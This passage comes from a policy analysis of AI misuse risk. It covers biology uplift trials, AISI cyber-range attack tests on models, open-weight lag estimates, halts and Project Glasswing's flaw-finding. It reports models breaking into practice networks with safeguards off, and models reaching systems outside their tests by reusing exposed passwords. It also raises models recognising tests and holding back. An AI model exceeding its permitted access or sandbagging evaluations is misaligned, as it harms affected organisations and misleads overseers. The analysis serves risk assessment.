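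Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. The models gave good step-by-step help with growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors an expert might have noticed. Novices with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the weeks, people with models came to find them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

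The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. Even a participant who completed every task would still have had more work to do to make a weapon.

These are good reasons to think that benchmark scores exaggerate the danger from novices, but weaker reasons to relax about current models. The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only partway through. Anthropic's models had gone through several more generations by November 2026, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Wrong DNA sequences are the sort of mistake a better model might stop making, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems already make fewer of them. People are also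 getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

Even a model that gives perfect written answers would not give anyone the manual skill that lab work requires. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could quite possibly find a large effect on DNA assembly and little effect elsewhere. Nobody can work this out from benchmarks, so a repeat would be very valuable.

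Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with a doctorate in virology already has the skills that the participants lacked, can recognise a bad answer, and is much closer to being able to cause harm. A little help might matter more to that person than a lot of help would to a beginner. The Active Site trial provides no evidence for or against this.

### What developers test for themselves

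Developers have published few trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator *Human uplift trials* covered seven companies and listed one such trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety document published with the model), people using that model scored about two and a half times as high as the control group.

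Participants in the Active Site trial also had Claude Opus 4. So in the same year, models of the same generation greatly improved people's plans but made no detectable difference to how many people finished the laboratory work. The trials used different people and tasks, and groups of ten are small, but the contrast suggests that a company that tests only planning will tend to overestimate what a novice could carry out.

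For later models, Anthropic has relied on its judgement of whether they meet two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and whether a model could replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same conclusion about CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

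An outside review by MCNAIR found the evidence for the September decision thin. As far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May, with an earlier model. They urged the company to develop new automated tests with outside help, run larger evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. These recommendations seem right, because the CB-2 decision matters most and no public trial like Active Site's supports it. A trial with experts would be harder to run, because there are fewer of them, their time is expensive and few would want to spend eight weeks on it.

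If Anthropic is right about well-resourced attackers, the first premise may already hold for them, though it is still unproven for lone beginners. This supports securing the model's weights more strongly than it supports withholding the product from the public.

### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using specialised AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, some of which outcompeted the natural virus they resembled. Doctors may one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the models' training data.

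The result attracted so much attention because the AI designed something new, whereas most earlier worries were about AI helping people copy something that already existed. It is good evidence that AI can design a small working virus, but poor evidence about uplift. No comparison group of scientists attempted the same task by older methods, so we don't know how much time or skill the models saved. About 95% of the designs failed, and finding the ones that worked took expert laboratory work. Even if given the same 300 designs, a beginner from the Active Site trial would probably have been unable to make or test any of them.

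The experiment makes chatbot safeguards less reassuring, because they have no effect on a separate model trained on genomes, and anyone can download some of these models. But it is a large step from a virus that infects bacteria to one that spreads among people. Gates's statement that small groups can now design new pathogens goes further than the Arc Institute's result or Anthropic's September 2026 judgement.

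### Attacks on simulated networks

In cybersecurity, a test can let the model carry out the whole attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges for this purpose. It also sets shorter puzzles in which a model has to break into a single system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests of the model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also had it attack The Last Ones, a range that represents a small company's network. A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps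 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one takeover. On a real network, failed attempts might set off alarms and make the next one harder. AISI's range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would normally trigger an alert.

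AISI soon had to revise its figures. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, in three of ten. A company that tests an early version of a model and releases a later one may therefore underestimate the released model's capabilities.

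OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working without supervision. A developer could not easily avoid them by not teaching its models to hack.

The newest range, Zero Energy, was meant to last longer. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive research and, unlike the earlier ranges, contains no deliberately weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed.

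| Range | Defences | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route in | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No active defenders | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls and no planted route, but no security team | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

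Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, because if the true rate were below about 78%, the chance of such a run would be less than one in twenty. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

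Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the result. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people monitoring them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real employees, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they in effect began with a foothold, though without passwords. The next version will separately test breaking in from outside and spreading from a foothold.

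Turning off the safeguards was the right choice for testing the first premise, because someone who steals the weights or gets around the protections has more or less the model that AISI tested. The same figures are much too pessimistic for judging the residual risk from the public product. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users.

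Two other tests suggest how stronger defences affect attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, describes 226 challenges built on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against fully hardened targets. The same model succeeded in every attempt against Zero Energy, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* covers a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen on a defended company network, in which only Claude Mythos got from first access to complete control.

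Some unplanned evidence also comes from real networks. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

The first premise has much better support in cybersecurity than in biology. An unprotected model could almost certainly help an unskilled person break into a poorly defended organisation, because the model can do nearly all of the work. It is less certain that this amounts to uplift towards *mass* harm. Taking over one research company would harm a limited number of people, whereas shutting down a region's hospitals would mean beating the defences of many organisations at once, some of which have security teams. No published test has covered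 anything like that.

### Tests of defence

The best-known test of AI on the other side is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest so far for building systems that find and repair software flaws with no human involvement. For the final, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the totals for the seven finalists together:

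- They found 54 of the 70 planted flaws, or 77%.
- They repaired 43 of the 70, or 61%.
- A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

A year earlier, the semifinalists found only 37%, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The newer totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems dealt with it, so a software company using just one would probably have done worse.

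The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. This gap matters because many of the world's operating systems and industrial devices rely on C code.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a rough estimate of how these shares would affect an attacker. If the defender repairs 61% of a program's flaws and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, about four should still be usable. The real number could be lower if both sides' tools find the same flaws, or higher because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

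The 45 minutes for a repair and the 15 hours for a break-in aren't comparable, so they don't show that defenders are winning. A repair closes one hole in one program, while a break-in gives an attacker a whole network. The competition also stopped timing once the repair was written, so 45 minutes is only a tiny part of D, the defence time. It ended in August 2025, so its systems used much weaker models than those used to attack Zero Energy.

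In a smaller test of defence, AISI staff spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for faulty settings in a copy of AISI's own research platform. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems. The staff knew the system well and worked together with the models, which is probably how most organisations will use AI for defence.

No published test has equally good models attack and defend the same realistic network. Such a test would be a better guide to the offence-defence balance than separate scores for attack and defence. AISI intends to add active defences to its ranges. These tests are difficult to run, partly because commercial security products block some attacks automatically, which can make it hard to tell whether the product or the defending model stopped an attack.

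### What the tests cannot measure

Many of the tests have become too easy. AISI uses its shorter cyber tasks to estimate the longest job a model can do reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Then Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure the limit of the model's abilities. Once a test is saturated, a far more dangerous model can get the same score. The Zero Energy test took five months to build and was saturated the first time AISI used it.

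A perfect score can also overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included the older ones or discussions of them. The 39% is the more relevant score for attacks that use recent flaws.

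Scores also depend on the tools and computing budget that testers give a model. AISI limits the computing that a model can use on its shorter tasks, because without a limit models succeed too often for the tasks to measure anything. In its ranges, models were still improving when they reached a much larger limit. Booz Allen gave its models no supporting software, and adding some cheap software was enough to overturn its ranking. AISI wants people to read its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a determined attacker may have better tools than the testers.

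Models can sometimes recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised this when assessing whether its models might act against their developers' wishes, but it also complicates tests for misuse. A model that deliberately held back would seem weaker than it is. In a simulated attack, a model could instead seem more dangerous than it is, because if it recognised that the network was fake, it might do things it would refuse to do to a real company. The score would then measure the model's ability fairly but be a poor guide to how it would respond to a criminal.

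Comparisons between models and people are often weak. AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its shorter tasks and very few of its longest tasks. For Zero Energy, no human team's attempt at breaking in is available for comparison. Some press coverage instead compared the model's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range.

A more basic difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with. The control groups in the biology trials had no AI, so those trials measure what AI adds in general. A developer deciding whether to withhold its next model needs to know what that model adds to the ones people can already get. AISI's tests on Zero Energy allow this comparison because they covered three models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra was a very large advance,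 with a success rate that left no room for improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra then cut the typical cost from $429 to $168 and the typical time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. For someone who already had an unprotected copy of GPT-6 Astra, the newer model would offer a cheaper and faster way to carry out the kind of attack they could already manage.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether a model adds to an attack. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift. The Active Site trial gave novices the same model and found no clear effect, but its confidence interval includes more than a doubling, so Anthropic could not have used the result to rule out uplift either. In cybersecurity, the doubt was resolved sooner. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few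 days of testing, the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" abilities. OpenAI later concluded that GPT-6 Astra did have them, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A biology trial is unlikely to give such a quick answer. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in the Active Site trial, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate. That is about five times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after their last laboratory session. In 2026, Anthropic moved to a new model every two or three months, from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos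 5.2 in November.

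## How long a head start lasts

Other developers are catching up with a model while testers are still working out what it adds to an attack. The head start, L, ends when likely misusers have an equivalent capability. Nobody can observe that moment directly, so researchers measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. This lag is a reasonable estimate of the head start over lone attackers and criminal groups, but a worse one for states.

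### The open-weight lag

The usual way to measure a head start is to test an open-weight model, find the closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

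The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has found longer lags. In spring 2026 CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

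Those figures are for general ability. For cyber ability, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on AISI's practice networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On the practice networks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders.

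Two later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new practice networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months later.

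| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
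| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 of them and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may overstate a model's ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this. The model scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public test of repairing software, but 42% to 78% on a private test that CAISI wrote. The longer estimates are therefore probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar tasks. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not make the special effort to get the best out of them that a determined attacker would.

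General ability can also be a bad guide to cyber ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index, which suggests that the lag had almost gone. But Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete AISI's hardest practice network, while AISI found that GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy on every completed run.

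One possible reason is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggested this in the summer to explain why Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude's answers would get few examples of advanced hacking. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a developer's filters make it harder for imitators to copy a model's hacking ability, as well as for criminals to use it.

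### One capability, followed from April to November

An average lag may not describe what happens after a sudden advance such as Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step practice attack. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

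Kimi K3 was further behind at turning known flaws into working attacks. In 41 tests on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, so by November anyone could probably download a model close to the one Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

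That puts L at about seven months for this capability. An attacker willing to accept a one-in-ten chance of success against a badly defended network had to wait less than four months. But both figures count from Anthropic's announcement, and L starts when the developer first has the capability, which may be weeks or months earlier. The extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the capability.

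How long a head start lasts also depends on the hardware an attacker needs to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. That need not cost much. AISI estimated that one attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But renting leaves records with the hosting company, so a cautious attacker might wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

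### Biology needs separate estimates

None of the lags in the table measures the ability to help with a biological weapon, and the other evidence is thin for a decision that could affect millions of people. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them than the US models did. But CAISI was checking whether the model would refuse and how much detail it gave, and did not mark the answers for accuracy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a test by SaferAI that placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind on both biology and cyber tasks.

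There may be hardly any lag left in written scientific knowledge. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and two points below Mythos Preview, but the test is too easy to separate the three models. The lag that matters is in harder tasks, such as working out why an experiment failed, and no public estimate tracks that lag over time.

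Specialised biological models need a separate estimate, because some take so little computing that a university group could be the first to develop a dangerous one. If the group publishes the weights with its paper, the head start, L, is zero. If it keeps them private, rivals' progress may depend more on finding the right data and expertise than on raising money. Averages for chatbots don't help estimate L in either case. A useful estimate would be based on when each biological ability first appeared, when weights for an equally capable model became public, and what training data the developers had left out.

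### Rivals, thieves and failed safeguards

A head start can end long before an open-weight model catches up. In April 2026, OpenAI needed only until the end of the month to release GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A rival's closed model does not give everyone the capability, because the rival has safeguards too. But the first developer no longer decides who gets access, and its caution is only as effective as its rival's. The sceptics also pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. That is mildly reassuring about closed releases with safeguards, but it is little evidence of what would happen if anyone could download the weights.

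If someone steals a model's weights, the developer immediately loses its head start over the thief, though perhaps not over anyone else. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, but a criminal might sell them or post them online. The developer may not know about the theft, so it could keep planning around a head start it has already lost. The lag estimates measure the time from one public release to another, so they don't account for theft.

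The size of the largest models gives some protection against theft. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters is 3 terabytes. A thief could copy that in under seven hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the copy would take about nine months, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing. Such limits would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or a thief from taking the training methods instead of the weights.

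Theft also makes long halts riskier. If the chance of a successful theft were 2% a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one theft would be about 22% over a year and about 45% over the 30-month halt in the invented biological case. Withholding the model from customers doesn't remove that risk.

Safeguards on a public model can also fail, but this usually matters less than theft or open release because the developer can ban the account and improve the filter. The failure then ends the head start only for some users, some of the time. A few failures may not be enough for a cyberattack that needs thousands of requests. One good answer to the right biology question could matter more, and it can't be taken back.

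### Why the cost keeps falling after the leader stops

Training a model with a given capability keeps getting cheaper even if the leader stops training. Pilz and colleagues identify two causes, better chips and better algorithms. The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled roughly every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If both trends held for a dangerous model, its training cost would halve about every six and a half months. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $80 million two years later.

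The computing needed to train a capable language model may have fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much computing to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have had help from distillation or from public benchmarks. Even so, a follower can evidently come close to the leader's score with less computing.

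Catching up may not require training a new model from the beginning. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage in which developers refine an existing model. So weights that are already public can become more dangerous without another large training run.

If the leading company stops, the field loses whatever it would have invented or published, and imitators have no newer answers from its models to copy. But chips still improve, and other researchers still find better algorithms.

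### Which defences fit into 4 to 12 months

Suppose L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 12 months. A defence that takes D months, with D in that range, is then ready in time with probability

(12 − D) / 8.

If a six-month halt delays misusers by three months and doesn't slow defenders, the range becomes 7 to 15 months. The defence times below are invented, and two of them come from the earlier cases. Applying the range to biology is also an assumption.

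| Defence | D | Chance it is ready without a halt | Chance with the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on 90% of machines | 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilding a hospital group's network | 8 months | 50% | 88% |
| Replacing devices that nobody can patch | 12 months | 0% | 38% |
| Clean air and respirators for most people | 60 months | 0% | 0% |

Uncertainty about the lag matters a great deal for the hospitals, but hardly at all for the patches or the clean air, because every value in the range gives the same answer for those two. Most of the cyber estimates are below eight months, so 50% is probably too high for the hospitals. A halt of a few months is most useful for defences that, like the hospitals', take a middling amount of time, and a government choosing when to ask for a halt should find out how many important defences are like this.

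### Who has to stop

A halt by one leading company adds little protection when its rivals are close behind, as they were in late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic alone had stopped, customers could have turned to OpenAI the same day. A halt adds more when the company is well ahead in one dangerous skill, but Mythos Preview's example suggests that even this lead over the nearest rival might last only weeks.

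A halt by all US developers would cover most of the world's AI computing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of AI computing installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. But Chinese companies produce the leading open-weight models, so the effect on L depends on what the US companies stop and when.

Take a Chinese open-weight developer that is five months behind. If the US companies develop a dangerous capability and withhold it from the public, defenders get five months of early access. If they stop training just before they reach it, and the Chinese developer keeps up its pace, the capability first appears five months later in weights that anyone can download. Misusers get it on the same day in both cases, but in the second one the defenders have had no early access at all. **A national halt in training can therefore shorten the head start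 to zero.**

If the worry is misuse, this is the strongest reason to prefer restricting release over stopping training. It assumes that Chinese developers would keep up without US models to learn from, which nobody has tested. With a seventh of the computing power and no new US model outputs to train on, they might take 15 months instead of five. That would give defenders ten more months to prepare respirators and DNA screening, but they still couldn't use the new model to look for software flaws.

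A halt that included Chinese developers would avoid this problem, and they have shown some willingness to wait. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls. Two weeks is enough time for some urgent patches, but the controls are much less effective once users have the weights.

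A much narrower agreement, in which the few companies with the best open-weight models delay publishing them, might provide most of the benefit against lone attackers. Everyone could continue training, and defenders could use the closed models. L would then depend on the best model from a company outside the agreement, or on theft.

Even a worldwide halt in training would not last indefinitely. It would have to cover post-training, or people could go on improving the weights they already have. If it also stopped research on algorithms, only better chips would lower the cost of training, and the $1 billion model would cost about $500 million after two years instead of $80 million. Far fewer groups could afford to break the agreement at that price, and governments would have fewer large computing centres to watch.

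## Cyber defence as observed since 2026

The main real-world test of preparing defences first is the period of about seven months between the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the arrival of an open-weight model close to it in capability. Defenders found far more flaws in that time than they could fix.

### Who got the model

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the code, and stage practice break-ins. Anthropic offered up to $100 million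 of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

One of the early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Power, water and healthcare were poorly represented among the first 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, many of them from those industries, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. The halt in general release therefore did almost no harm to the first partners, but a water company outside that group had to use weaker models for at least eight weeks.

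In August Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to many more defenders in a restricted form. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could have the model scan their code and would receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but could not give it other instructions. This is much safer than giving customers direct access to the model, but an attacker could still submit stolen code, or open-source code that thousands of other organisations run, and exploit the flaws it lists.

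Comparable models became available to others in stages. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it would also release only to selected companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the end of April. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that blocked any cyber work useful for attack as well as defence. A US government order interrupted access to it that month. These models all had safeguards. The first comparable model that attackers could download without safeguards was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot published its model about five months after that prediction.

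### Finding the flaws

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the partners together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

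These are the partners' own figures, relayed by Anthropic, and the update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 they had repaired. The Firefox comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

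A public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, so there is good reason to withhold some of them. By convention, people who find a flaw give the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch is ready. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the details. The fingerprint shows that Anthropic recorded something on a given date, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

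Outsiders have been able to check some of this for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find there. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded some of the first figures.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
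| Flaws that maintainers had fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94% of them genuine. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet judged the other nine.

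The two accounts are partly compatible, because reviewers at a security firm check whether the code has the fault the model describes, while a maintainer also checks whether anybody could reach that code in normal use. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, and those probably include more mistakes.

### Writing the patches

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes, 217, because it uses entries in the detailed ledger that accompanies the dashboard. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures. The 12% share may be too low because some of the reports were wrong. If half of the unreviewed reports were mistaken, maintainers would have fixed about 18% of the real flaws.

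The delay comes more from maintainers' workload than from the difficulty of the repairs. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and reports arrive much faster than they can deal with them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, although an average taken that early probably leaves out the slowest cases.

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the number of reported but unfixed flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Clearing them at three a day would take nearly four years, even if no more were reported. Six more months of delay at the same pace would have added only about 600 fixes. Hiring more people to check and write patches would have done more than the delay, and could have started without a halt.

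Companies that repair their own code are much quicker than open-source projects. Anthropic says that customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. That is more than three times as many repairs as Glasswing's open-source effort recorded in seven months, though Anthropic does not say how serious the customers' flaws were. The customers had paid staff and didn't need to persuade outsiders to accept their changes.

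In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, including automated patching. The credits pay for model use, but tired volunteers still have to decide whether to accept the resulting patches.

### Getting the patches installed

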